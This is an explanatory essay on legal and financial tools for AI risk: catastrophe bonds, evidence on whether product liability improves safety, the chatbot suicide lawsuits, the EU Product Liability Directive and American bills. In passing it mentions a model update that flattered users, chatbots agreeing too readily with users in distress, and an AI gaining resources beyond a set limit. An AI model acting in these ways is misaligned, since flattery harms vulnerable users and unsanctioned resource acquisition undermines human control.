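Investors already carry some of the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes through catastrophe bonds. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes similar bonds for AI. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, which would hold it in safe assets, and the developer would pay them a yearly return. If a defined disaster happened, the money would go towards the damage and the investors would lose it. The trigger could be a court judgment, which is accurate but slow, or a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to resources above a set limit, which is quick but hard to define well.

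Investors in the bonds would set the basic price through the return they accept. Each developer would also pay a surcharge based on an independent index of its safety practices, so safer developers would pay less. AI Frontiers estimates that investors would lose 2% of their money in an average year and demand a coupon of 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would raise $350 million to $500 million.

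At that size the bonds would hardly affect safety. Even if the whole range from 10% to 14% reflected safety practices, a developer with $100 million of bonds would save only $4 million a year by moving from the worst rating to the best. The bonds would also cover only 0.1% of a $500 billion disaster. According to AI Frontiers, the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, especially if regulators made the bonds compulsory. Regulators would probably have to do so, since a developer would pay at least five times the expected loss.

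AI Frontiers adds that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, this would suggest that the danger was greater than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might instead refuse the bonds because a serious AI disaster would probably also push down technology shares, and they would lose money on both at once.

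## What lawsuits have done for safety in other industries, and so far in AI

American courts widened product liability law in the 1970s and 1980s, and the number of suits grew enormously. This gives a rough test of whether liability makes companies careful, because if it does, accidents should have fallen faster as lawsuits multiplied. Polinsky and Shavell collected the studies of that period, and none of the researchers who looked at a particular industry could show that more lawsuits had led to fewer accidents.

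### Accident rates while lawsuits multiplied

The law professor George Priest compared national accident statistics with the growth in litigation and saw no effect on accidents. His figures covered broad categories that included many accidents not caused by faulty products, such as falls from sound ladders. Polinsky and Shavell accept that this could hide a small improvement, but they think a large one would have shown up unless faulty products cause only a small share of accidents.

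Defective products may well cause only a small share of accidental deaths. Suppose that 100,000 people a year die in accidents, that defective products cause 5% of those deaths, and that lawsuits prevent a fifth of the deaths from defective products. Total deaths would fall by 1%, which nobody could distinguish from the ordinary variation between years. Yet the lawsuits would save 1,000 lives a year, worth $10 billion if each life is valued at $10 million.

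Andrew Craig and Robert Martin each studied a single product, the small private aircraft. Manufacturers spent $24 million defending and settling liability claims in 1976 and $210 million in 1986. Martin found that the rate of fatal accidents fell more slowly from 1970 to 1989, under strict liability, than from 1950 to 1969. But Martin was a lawyer who had represented the manufacturer Beech Aircraft before Congress, so he was not neutral. His comparison also assumes that the rate would otherwise have kept falling at the old pace, although the easiest improvements usually come first. Private planes fly for decades, so a safer design takes a long time to change the national accident rate.

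In 2008 Randy Nelson and James Drews reached the more damaging conclusion that strict liability had raised the accident rate. They argued that it depressed sales of new planes, so people kept flying older, more dangerous ones. Sales fell from 17,811 planes in 1978 to 1,143 a decade later, and Cessna stopped making several models. The manufacturers blamed the cost of liability, but a deep recession and very high interest rates also hit the industry in the early 1980s.

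John Graham studied the effect of lawsuits on car safety in two ways. He first tested whether deaths among car occupants between 1950 and 1988 fell as courts reported more cases about how well cars protect people in a crash. Deaths were slightly higher when there were more cases, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Reported cases are a poor measure of the pressure lawsuits put on carmakers, because most suits settle and are never reported.

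He then examined five safety problems in detail, including the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could explode in a collision. He concluded that Ford had changed the tank because of its reputation and the federal regulator, which opened an investigation and tightened its standards. He did not think liability had been necessary for the improvement in any of the five cases, but he thought it had contributed in most of them and had sometimes made the improvement happen sooner.

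The Pinto recall also shows how hard it is to separate the effects of lawsuits, regulation and press coverage. In February 1978 a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages to a teenager burned in a Pinto fire, though the judge later cut the award to $3.5 million. In May the regulator announced that it considered the fuel tank defective, and in June Ford agreed to a recall. Journalists had been writing about the fires since the previous summer.

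Richard Manning studied the combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus. Families brought an average of two suits a year against its makers from 1978 to 1980, and 217 a year from 1985 to 1987. The vaccine stayed the same, but its price rose twentyfold and more than a million fewer preschool children received it. Lawsuits could hardly have made the vaccine safer in the way the families wanted, because later research cast doubt on whether it caused the permanent brain damage that many of them alleged. A company sued over harm its product doesn't cause can't prevent that harm by changing the product, so it can only raise its price or leave the market.

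### What the studies leave open

Goldberg and Zipursky object in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* that these researchers compared one kind of liability with another. Before the 1960s, an injured customer could already sue a careless manufacturer for negligence. The researchers studied whether safety improved when courts began to judge whether the product was defective instead of whether the manufacturer was careless. They did not study how safe products would be if nobody could sue.

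Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, call this objection implausible. They argue that if fear of negligence suits had made companies take precautions, the broader law should have made them take more, and accidents should have fallen.

But under Shavell's own model, the developer in the earlier example spends $30 million on safety under either strict liability or a clear negligence standard, and nothing if there is no liability and users are unsuspecting. Researchers who watched a country switch between the two rules would see no change in care, but would be wrong to conclude that liability did nothing. Polinsky and Shavell answer that courts applying negligence may overlook some worthwhile precautions. For example, a court might not know that the speed at which a factory cools its glass bottles affects whether they crack later. Strict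 liability would then add those precautions, but they might be few compared with those negligence had already produced.

The studies are more useful for judging the effect of additional suits. In the example, a developer under a negligence rule raises its safety spending from $10 million to $30 million when the share of harm that victims collect rises from 30% to 50%. Suits against the makers of planes and vaccines increased far more than that, apparently without making either product safer. Either the companies were already taking most of the precautions worth taking, or the suits didn't reward the right ones. This is some reason to doubt that more lawsuits will make an industry safer when it already faces many. It is little help in predicting their effect on an industry that has hardly faced any, as was true of chatbot makers until late 2024.

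Goldberg and Zipursky also think that planes and vaccines are unusual products, because a plane that isn't safe can't do its job, and biology and federal approval limit what a vaccine maker can change. Polinsky and Shavell reply that a manufacturer can add a backup for a plane's landing gear, strengthen its frame, or use an inactivated virus in a vaccine instead of a weakened one. The makers did have choices, but a vaccine maker had to get approval before changing a vaccine, which took years.

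In 1983, by contrast, George Eads and Peter Reuter reported from interviews with executives at large companies that liability influenced product design more than regulation or reputation did, though the executives often couldn't tell what the courts wanted them to change. Polinsky and Shavell leave such research out because it doesn't measure accidents. They add that two surveys by the same business organisation, in 1986 and 1987, produced markedly different results. They also correctly point out that Goldberg and Zipursky cite no study in which liability reduced accident rates.

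Neither side can easily separate the effect of lawsuits from that of other pressures on a company. Goldberg and Zipursky point out that suits uncover facts for journalists and regulators, whose work leads to further suits. Polinsky and Shavell respond that any such effect should still have shown up as fewer accidents. But lawyers can keep the facts to themselves. Defective Firestone tyres probably caused several hundred deaths before the recall in 2000. *The New York Times* reported in 2001 that lawyers suing the company had noticed a pattern of failures by 1996 but had not told the regulator, because they feared that an inconclusive investigation would hurt their cases. Graham proposed banning confidential settlements in product cases so that consumers would learn about dangers sooner.

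### Evidence from a law that removed liability

In 1994 Congress barred most suits against the makers of small aircraft once a plane is 18 years old. In a 2012 study, the economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared planes on either side of this cut-off. They found that a plane's chance of an accident fell once its maker was shielded from most suits. They also found signs that owners and pilots became more careful, presumably because their families could no longer collect from the manufacturer.

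This is a better test than a comparison of decades, because the date a plane turns 18 has little to do with recessions or new regulations. But it measures only the owner's behaviour. The manufacturer had built the plane long before and could do little about its design, so the study doesn't show whether liability had made the company more careful at that stage. The result supports the textbook worry that compensation makes victims careless, but these victims were trained pilots who controlled most of the risk, so it would be a stretch to apply it to a suicidal teenager.

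Cessna resumed making small planes after the law passed. The industry's shipments roughly tripled by 2000 but were still less than a fifth of their 1978 level. Old planes were a large part of the manufacturers' legal exposure, so this partial recovery suggests liability was only one cause of the collapse.

For the years 1981 to 2000, Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd compared accidental deaths, other than in motor vehicles, between states that limited tort suits and states that didn't. Viscusi, an economist who has studied liability since the 1980s, reports in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* that they estimated the limits had saved 24,000 lives over the two decades. He takes this as evidence that less liability makes people safer. The suggested explanation is that liability raises the price of things that protect people, such as medicines and safety equipment, so people buy less of them.

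The mechanism is possible, and the vaccine is an example. But the estimate is hard to interpret because states that limit lawsuits also differ from other states in their hospitals, incomes and politics, and most of the deaths involved no defective product. One reform, which reduced damages when a victim's insurance had already paid, was associated with more deaths rather than fewer.

Viscusi also compared states that allow punitive damages with states that don't, and found no difference in toxic accidents, chemical releases or accidental deaths. Even with perfect data, this would be weak evidence that punitive damages don't improve safety, because a company that sells nationally can face them in most states wherever its factory is. The same is true of an AI developer, wherever it is based.

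### Legal costs and lost products

Polinsky and Shavell estimate legal expenses at about a dollar for each dollar a victim receives, though in the summary of their article they put them at more than a dollar. Most of their figures describe torts in general. In Texas, one study found that victims got 57 cents of each dollar defendants paid, which works out to about 75 cents in expenses for each dollar received. In the vaccine suits, expenses were about $5 for each dollar received. A victim's health insurer often takes part of the money too, which makes the expenses for each dollar she keeps higher.

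Whether that is too much depends on how many injuries the suits prevent. Suppose that suits in one industry deliver $1 billion a year to victims and cost another $1 billion to run. If the payments to victims count only as transfers, the suits break even by preventing 100 deaths a year, valued at $10 million each. None of the studies of accident rates was precise enough to detect a change of 100 deaths a year in a large industry, so they can't settle whether the benefits of liability exceed its costs.

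Lawsuits can also stop a company from making something useful. Viscusi and Michael Moore compared American manufacturers' liability costs with their spending on research. When liability costs were a low or moderate share of sales, companies with higher costs spent more on research and introduced more products. At very high levels, the relation reversed. Viscusi admits that it is difficult to tell which caused which, but the pattern makes sense, because a moderate risk of being sued gives a company a reason to design something safer and a severe risk gives it a reason to leave the market.

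He also thinks that judges and juries are biased against new dangers. He asked a group of state judges which of two drugs a company should sell. The old one killed one patient in 100,000. The best estimate for the new one was one in 150,000, but the true figure might have been anything from zero to one in 50,000. Although the new drug was safer on average, 57% chose the old one, explaining that people blame a company less for a familiar risk. The developer of a chatbot that gave better medical advice than the web pages it replaced could lose in court for the same reason.

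In another experiment, Viscusi told mock jurors that a carmaker had used the federal regulator's own method to compare the cost of a safety improvement with the lives it would save. The jurors still awarded punitive damages. An AI developer that wrote down how many deaths it expected a safeguard to prevent, and then decided against it, would run the same risk, which adds to the incentive not to investigate harms.

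The clearest evidence that liability can reduce innovation comes from medical implants. Around 1990 the maker of a jaw implant went bankrupt after many of its devices failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont won nearly all the cases, but spent about ten years and more than $40 million on them. It and other suppliers stopped selling such materials to makers of permanent implants. In a 2022 study, Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that patenting of new implants fell by about a third compared with other medical devices. They found no significant effect on the suppliers' own patenting.

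Suppliers of AI models could react in the same way. Suppose a start-up pays $50,000 a year for access to a model that it uses in a counselling app for teenagers. If the supplier has a 3% chance each year of being sued over a user's suicide, and the suit would cost $2 million to defend, its expected legal cost is $60,000 a year, more than the start-up pays. The supplier would be better off refusing the account, even if the app prevented more suicides than it caused.

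### Where chatbots differ from planes, cars and vaccines

Polinsky and Shavell expect liability to add little where buyers are well informed and regulation is strong. Planes, cars and vaccines fit that description. One federal agency approved every aircraft design, another set crash standards for cars, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licensed vaccines. No American agency has to approve a general-purpose chatbot before millions of people use it, so lawsuits could do more to make chatbots safer than they could for aircraft.

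However, a court may not fill that gap well. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a shield that stops a lawnmower from throwing stones. If buyers and regulators don't know that the shield works, a judge may not know either. The same is true of a training method that makes a model less likely to agree too readily with its users.

People who buy private planes usually fly them themselves, so they have good reason to study the safety record. Chatbot users often pay nothing, start with homework, and can't foresee that they will be confiding in the chatbot six months later. But newspapers have covered the deaths of chatbot users heavily, and few products get as much attention from journalists as ChatGPT. The studies of planes and vaccines are therefore a better guide to dangers that the press has already publicized than to those that only a plaintiff's lawyer would find.

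These studies also provide little evidence about harm to bystanders. Craig and Martin counted mainly people who had chosen to fly, Graham counted people inside cars, and Manning studied a vaccine that hurt only those who received it. None of these findings weakens the case for letting bystanders' families sue, as Suzanne Adams's estate has done.

The largest difference is how quickly a company can change products already in use. If Cessna improved a wing in 1975, the planes it had sold in 1960 still had the old one. OpenAI can change ChatGPT for every user within a day, so a lawsuit can affect safety much sooner. People also can't respond to higher prices by keeping an older chatbot, as they could with a plane. The problem that Nelson and Drews found could still arise in another form if lawsuits made the leading chatbots so cautious that users moved to open-weight models without safeguards.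 A company can also remove a safeguard within a day, as the Raines say OpenAI did shortly before it launched GPT-4o.

Viscusi and Moore's finding suggests that the same suits could have opposite effects on large and small developers. If each of the 33 coordinated cases against OpenAI ended in an award of $6 million, like K.G.M.'s against Meta and YouTube, the total would be $198 million, less than the $300 million of insurance OpenAI reportedly has. For OpenAI, that total is probably in the range where liability encourages safer products. It is also more than four times the $44.7 million for which Character Technologies was selling its whole business and a technology licence.

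### What chatbot makers changed, and when

The companies themselves announced the following changes.

| Date | Change | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | Character.AI promises stricter filters for minors and a notice after an hour of use | Megan Garcia sues the same day |
| 12 December 2024 | Character.AI introduces a separate model for teenagers and promises parental controls | Two Texas families had sued three days earlier |
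| Late April 2025 | OpenAI withdraws a GPT-4o update that flattered users | Users had complained for several days |
| 4 August 2025 | OpenAI adds reminders to take a break | Press reports of delusions among users |
| 29 August 2025 | Meta says it is training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or romance with teenagers | Reuters had published Meta's permissive internal rules two weeks earlier, and a senator had opened an inquiry |
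| 29 September 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls | The Raines had sued on 26 August, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had demanded information from seven companies |
| 27 October 2025 | OpenAI reports that it has retrained GPT-5 to respond better to users in distress | The same suit and inquiry |
| 29 October 2025 | Character.AI announces that minors will lose open-ended chat by 25 November | More families had sued, California had passed a law on companion chatbots, and senators had proposed a ban for minors the day before |
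| January 2026 | OpenAI starts estimating users' ages from their behaviour | Seven more suits in November |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o from ChatGPT | The same suits, most of them about GPT-4o |

Character.AI announced new filters the day Garcia sued, but the timing is weaker evidence that suits work than it seems. Filters take more than a day to build, so the company must have begun the work before the suit. It had already added a pop-up that sent users who mentioned suicide to a crisis line. A company that expects a suit, or a call from a reporter who has read the complaint, also has a reason to save its announcements for that day.

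Publicity alone can push companies to make their products safer. Meta changed its chatbots' behaviour towards teenagers within about two weeks of the Reuters story, without an injury suit over them. OpenAI withdrew the flattering update because users disliked it, and it announced the break reminders three weeks before the Raines sued. Galasso and Luo found something similar in medicine. After newspapers reported in 2009 that hospital scanners had given patients far too much radiation, manufacturers patented more technology for reducing the dose.

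Regulators plausibly led Character.AI to make the most drastic change, closing open-ended chat to minors. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators, not lawsuits. But a company that denies liability in court is unlikely to credit the plaintiffs, so its silence is weak evidence that the lawsuits had no effect. Character.AI could have kept improving the filters for minors, who made up less than a tenth of its users, but it stopped offering them its main service. Economists don't expect ordinary negligence suits to make companies cut back an activity in this way, and a proposed federal ban gave Character.AI a more direct reason to do so.

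The case that lawsuits have improved AI safety is strongest for GPT-4o. OpenAI removed the model on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but brought it back for paying users within days because the users most attached to it protested. Market pressure therefore worked against safety. OpenAI withdrew the model for good three months after seven suits, most of them about conversations with it. OpenAI explained that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and running an old model for so few people costs money. But that is true of any unpopular model, and few of those are the subject of so many lawsuits, so the suits may also have influenced the decision.

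Graham's distinction between causing an improvement and bringing it forward applies to OpenAI's parental controls. Character.AI had offered parents a weekly report on their children's use since March 2025, so OpenAI would probably have built something similar eventually. The Raines' suit and the publicity around it probably sped up the release. OpenAI said on the day the family sued that controls were coming, promised a week later to release them within a month, and did so.

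It matters whether publicity or liability led developers to make changes. If publicity moves them, the first suit has a large effect and the thirtieth almost none, because newspapers lose interest. If liability moves them, the effect should grow as cases accumulate and a trial gets closer. OpenAI made the most changes in the three months after the Raines sued, when there were few cases but a lot of coverage, which favours the publicity explanation. But the easiest changes also come first, so a later slowdown wouldn't prove that lawsuits had stopped having an effect.

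### Whether the changes protected anyone

Most of the early changes were for minors. Protecting children meets little political opposition, and the law also favors a focus on minors because their families can cancel the terms of service. But most of the people who died in the first California cases were adults, whom parental controls couldn't have helped. Even for minors, the controls work only if a parent knows that the child uses ChatGPT and the child agrees to link their accounts, and the child can later unlink them.

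Adults gained more from the retraining of GPT-5. OpenAI reported that in difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, the new version behaved as intended 91% of the time, against 77% for the previous one, so failures fell by about 60%. OpenAI wrote the tests, chose what counted as a good reply and published the result while it was defending a lawsuit. It also chose hard cases, so the figures don't show how often real conversations go wrong.

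People continued to die after these changes, including Wan Bowen and Mathias Habib. Their deaths don't show that the safeguards are useless, because nobody knows how many people would have died without them.

Researchers can't yet do for chatbots even what Priest did for products in general, because no public body counts deaths or psychiatric crises in which a chatbot played a part. The number of lawsuits is a poor substitute, since it depends on lawyers and newspapers as well as on injuries. OpenAI has the best data. It has estimated how many of its users show signs of suicidal planning each week, and it can grade its models' replies to them. If it regularly published the estimates and grades and let outsiders check a sample, researchers could see within weeks whether they changed after a lawsuit, a news story or a new law, rather than needing decades as Martin did.

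## Statutes, safe harbours and regulation

American judges have so far decided AI cases individually, using rules developed for older technologies such as tugs, cars and kettles. Legislatures can change those rules for all such cases. The European Union has made it easier to sue software companies. Some members of Congress have proposed doing the same, while others have proposed shielding AI developers from lawsuits.

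### What the European directive covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a product liability law of 1985. Member states must put its rules into their own law, and may be neither stricter nor more lenient than the text except where it gives them a choice. The new rules cover products that a company first supplies in the EU after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which left products launched on that day under neither the old rules nor the new ones. A correction in May 2026 fixed this.

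Software is a product under the directive. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that this includes software that runs in the cloud, and that the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. In Europe, OpenAI couldn't defend itself by arguing, as it does in California, that ChatGPT is a service.

Information is still not a product under EU law. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against an Austrian who had followed a newspaper's health column. The column recommended applying a poultice of grated horseradish for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and her skin reacted badly. She lost because the mistake was in the advice, not in the newspaper as an object. The developer of a chatbot that gave the same advice would have a weaker defence, because the software that wrote it is a product, but would certainly cite the ruling.

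The maker is liable without fault if the product lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This test resembles California's consumer expectations test, and the victim doesn't have to propose a safer design. The court also considers the needs of the product's intended users, which matters for a chatbot aimed at teenagers.

American courts mostly judge a product as it was when the maker sold it. Under the directive, a product has to be safe for as long as the maker controls it, and a maker that can send out updates still has control. According to Deutscher Bundestag's *Erste Lesung zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the German government's reason is that such a maker can still prevent defects. Showing that the original GPT-4o was safe would not excuse OpenAI for an update like the one that made the model flatter its users. OpenAI would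 also be liable for failing to send out an update that safety required. But a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so a European family suing OpenAI would need more than evidence that GPT-5 behaved better than GPT-4o.

Two defences that help OpenAI in America would fail under the directive. A company can't limit this liability by contract, so OpenAI's $100 cap would not apply. It also can't pay the victim less because someone else was partly to blame. In the earlier example, a killer bore 70% of the fault for a $10 million loss and OpenAI owed $3.7 million in California. Under the directive, it would owe the full loss recognised by national law if a defect had helped to cause the death. It could still owe less if the victim was partly at fault.

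The directive covers death, bodily injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used professionally. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) notes that it removes the old €500 threshold for property damage and the caps on total liability. But only people can claim, not companies, and the directive doesn't cover purely financial loss. Someone who lost money through a chatbot's bad tax advice would have no claim, and neither would a company in Hugging Face's position.

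If the maker is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the maker's authorised representative in the EU. A representative may have little money. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), the German parliament has asked the government to consider making representatives buy liability insurance.

### Evidence and presumptions

A European victim must still prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them. But if she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

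American plaintiffs have long had broader rights of discovery, but this is a large change in Germany, where courts could previously order such disclosure only in a few kinds of case. According to A&O Shearman, the new German act also lets courts order disclosure by outsiders, such as suppliers and regulators. A court can have an independent expert examine source code or training data before deciding what the other side may see. Deutscher Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026) reports that Gerhard Wagner, a law professor in Berlin, had doubted at a hearing in April that a member state could extend disclosure to outsiders. A supplier might therefore challenge the German rule.

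The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. Once the victim has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused any harm typical of such a defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The maker can rebut all these presumptions.

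If Wan Bowen had lived in Germany and the new law had applied, her parents could have asked for OpenAI's records of testing and filtering, and a refusal would have counted against the company. They could probably also have relied on the presumption of causation, because death soon after stopping an epilepsy drug is a typical result of bad advice about stopping it. The family of someone who died by suicide would get less help, because a court may not regard suicide as a typical result of a chatbot agreeing too readily.

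The maker has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the maker controlled the product. What the maker itself knew is irrelevant, so it gains nothing by skipping a test that others run. This removes one reason not to test for a flaw, but testing is still worth its cost to the maker only if enough victims receive compensation.

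The same defence gives companies less reason to do research beyond the current state of knowledge. If a company discovered a new kind of flaw and published the finding, both it and its rivals would lose the defence for later harm caused by flaws of that kind. Member states may withdraw the defence for some products, and Eversheds Sutherland reports that Hungary has limited it for medicines.

### Countries that are late

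At least four EU member states have finished changing their laws to implement the new Product Liability Directive. Reed Smith's *EU product liability directive where things stand with member state transposition* lists Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia, and Germany published its act on 27 October 2026. In early November, Eversheds Sutherland counted 13 states with no significant progress, including France and Spain. A Swedish parliamentary committee has backed an act that would take effect on 1 January 2027, three weeks after the deadline, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Ireland's government expects to meet the deadline but had published no draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

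A person generally can't rely on a directive against a private company until her country has put it into law. A French user hurt in January 2027 by a newly launched chatbot might therefore have to sue under the old rules. French judges would have to interpret those rules in line with the directive as far as they could, and she might be able to sue the state for losses caused by its delay. The delay matters less to developers, because a company that sells one model throughout the EU will face the new rules in Germany anyway.

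National laws also differ. According to Eversheds Sutherland, Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the test of how difficult proof must be before a court helps the victim.

Older products remain under the 1985 rules, and OpenAI might argue that ChatGPT is one of them because it has been available since 2022. According to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, a substantial modification or update may bring a product under the new law. A new model behind the same website looks like a substantial modification, while a small weekly adjustment probably isn't one. Courts will have to decide which changes count.

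The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have helped people who had to prove fault, for example by letting courts presume that a company's carelessness had caused an AI system's harmful output. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) reports that the Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025, during a debate about over-regulation, and describes a shift from liability towards checking AI systems before they do harm. Victims who can't use the product liability rules, such as a business that lost money or a patient whose hospital used a sound AI system carelessly, must therefore rely on national law without the proposed presumptions.

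Britain may follow the European model. Its Law Commission proposed in October 2026 that software and AI systems should count as products, but its final report isn't due until late 2027.

### American bills and California's laws

The nearest American equivalent is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025. It would define AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers under federal law for a defective design, a missing warning or a broken promise about the product. A deployer would be liable if it had substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. Developers couldn't use their terms of service to waive users' rights, and states could still pass stronger laws. The bill would settle whether ChatGPT is a product, but plaintiffs would still find it difficult to prove that its design was defective.

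Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that in autumn 2026 a bipartisan group of senators sought civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models when someone misuses them. The senators argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents.

Criminal liability could deter people whom damages can't, because a manager whose company is too poor to pay for a disaster may still fear prison. But a prosecutor usually has to prove a guilty state of mind, and in an attack by rogue agents, perhaps no one intended or expected the harm. Fear of prosecution could also make engineers write down less about the risks they notice.

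Congress has passed neither proposal, but California's AB 316 has been in force since January 2026. It bars defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy but leaves them every other defence, including evidence about cause, foreseeability and other people's fault. The barred argument would probably have failed in most cases anyway, so the law makes suits simpler but is unlikely to have much effect on what developers pay.

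Another California law, SB 243, may matter more. Since January 2026 it has required operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who mention suicide, and to remind users they know to be minors every three hours to take a break. Someone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more, plus lawyers' fees. A user who proved ten violations would get $10,000 even if she couldn't put a dollar value on her distress. The fees make such a case worth a lawyer's time. OpenAI may argue that ChatGPT isn't a companion chatbot.

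### Shields and pre-emption

In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed the RISE Act, which would protect a developer when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses its system to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish a description of the model's testing and limits and the instructions that govern its behaviour. A reckless developer would lose the protection. The doctor or lawyer would remain liable.

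The bill makes sense where the professional can catch the mistake. A lawyer can check whether a cited case exists, but a radiologist can't easily tell that a model misses one type of tumour more often than its published tests suggest. In that situation, the bill would give the developer less reason to fix the flaw. Hospitals that pay for the mistakes would still put some pressure on the developer, because they would prefer a more accurate model.

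Pre-emption means that federal law overrides state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to bar states from enforcing laws that regulate AI for a period of ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the provision. The provision would probably not have barred most injury suits. It covered any state "law or regulation" on AI, and in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002) the Supreme Court held that similar words didn't bar a negligence suit over a woman's death from a boat's propeller. Statutes written specifically for AI, such as AB 316, were more likely to be pre-empted.

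In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president's order can't cancel state tort law, so this one is a greater threat to particular statutes than to the suits against OpenAI.

Pre-emption can be reasonable when a federal agency has examined the product. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred a patient's suit over the design of a heart catheter because the FDA had reviewed that device in detail. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), it let a musician who had lost an arm after a drug injection sue over the warning on the label, although the FDA had approved it. The ten-year ban would have removed state rules on chatbots without replacing them with any such federal review.

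### The attorneys general and the American Law Institute

While Congress debated, the states used existing laws. Taylor and colleagues report that eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in their own state's courts. The attorneys general allege that ChatGPT's design exposed children and other vulnerable users to serious risks.

Suits brought by a state avoid much of the under-enforcement that weakens private suits. The state never accepted OpenAI's terms of service, so their arbitration clause doesn't bind it. Many state laws also set a penalty for each violation. If a law allowed $5,000 per violation and a court counted one violation for each of 100,000 children, OpenAI would owe $500 million, and the state wouldn't have to prove how badly each child was hurt.

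A penalty based on the number of users rather than the amount of harm may be far too high or far too low, and the money goes mainly to the state. A company accused of marketing an unsafe product as safe can also reduce its legal risk by advertising safety less, which protects nobody. The design allegations against OpenAI avoid this problem, because the company could prevent similar claims in future only by changing the product.

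A slower change may come from the American Law Institute, the private body of judges, lawyers and professors that writes the *Restatements*. In 2024 it began a project on civil liability for AI, with Geistfeld as reporter, or chief drafter. The project will produce principles, which the institute uses to recommend rules to courts and legislatures when there is little settled law to summarise. Principles are not binding, but judges often follow the institute. Most states adopted strict product liability after its *Restatement (Second)* endorsed it in 1965.

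The institute took about six years to complete its *Restatement* on product liability, and at that pace the AI principles would be ready around 2030. Geistfeld worries that strict liability makes customers pay twice for insurance, which suggests he won't favour it for every AI injury, though the institute's members will vote on the final text.

### When rules work better than lawsuits

Lawsuits hold companies liable after harm happens, while regulation tells them in advance what to do. Shavell's 1984 article lists four factors that should determine the choice between them: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, how likely the injurer is to avoid being sued, and what each system costs to run.

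Developers usually know more than regulators about what their models do and what a safeguard would cost, which favours liability over regulation. This advantage shrinks for kinds of disaster that have never happened. A government can also test a model against secret weapons data that no company has.

Lawsuits do little to restrain a developer that can't pay the damages, but a rule requiring a safeguard works even on such a developer, provided that someone enforces it before a disaster happens.

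Regulation is better than lawsuits for harms that are small, slow or hard to trace, because developers can escape being sued for them. A regulator can check how often a chatbot gets drug doses wrong without waiting for a patient to notice symptoms such as prolonged tiredness.

Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation, because courts spend money only when somebody has been hurt, while a regulator has to check careful and careless companies alike. Inspecting every shop that uses a chatbot would be impractical, but only a few companies build the most advanced models, so inspecting them all would cost little compared with the harm they might do.

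A numerical example shows how these factors interact. The best level of safety spending is $30 million for the developer in the earlier examples and $20 million for a second developer, whose model does half as much harm at every level of spending. The regulator can't tell them apart, so it sets one minimum for both. Liability is strict, and the figures are in millions of dollars.

| Policy | Riskier developer spends | Safer developer spends | Total cost of safety and harm |
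|---|---|---|---|
| Liability, victims collect everything | 30 | 20 | 87.5 |
| Liability, victims collect 20% | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| Minimum of 30, no liability | 30 | 30 | 90 |
| Minimum of 20, no liability | 20 | 20 | 92.5 |
| Minimum of 20, and victims collect everything | 30 | 20 | 87.5 |

Perfect liability does better than the best single rule because each developer chooses the level that suits its own model. But the advantage is only $2.5 million, while weak liability costs society $60 million more than the rule. A minimum of 20 is a sensible precaution for a legislature that doesn't know how well the courts will work. It adds no cost if victims collect everything, and if they collect only 20%, it reduces the total cost from 150 to 92.5.

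The example assumes that the regulator inspects well and knows roughly what is worth requiring. A minimum of $40 million for both would cost $98 million, still far below the cost of weak liability. A rule that made developers spend the $30 million on paperwork would be worse than no rule.

Shavell also thought that regulation and liability should work together, and that a company that obeys the rules shouldn't automatically escape liability. If it did, the riskier developer would have no reason to go beyond the required 20.

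### Gap-filler or centrepiece

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in the online magazine *Lawfare* in 2024 that tort law should mostly fill gaps until Congress creates proper regulation of advanced AI. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that tort law should have the main role and regulation should supplement it.

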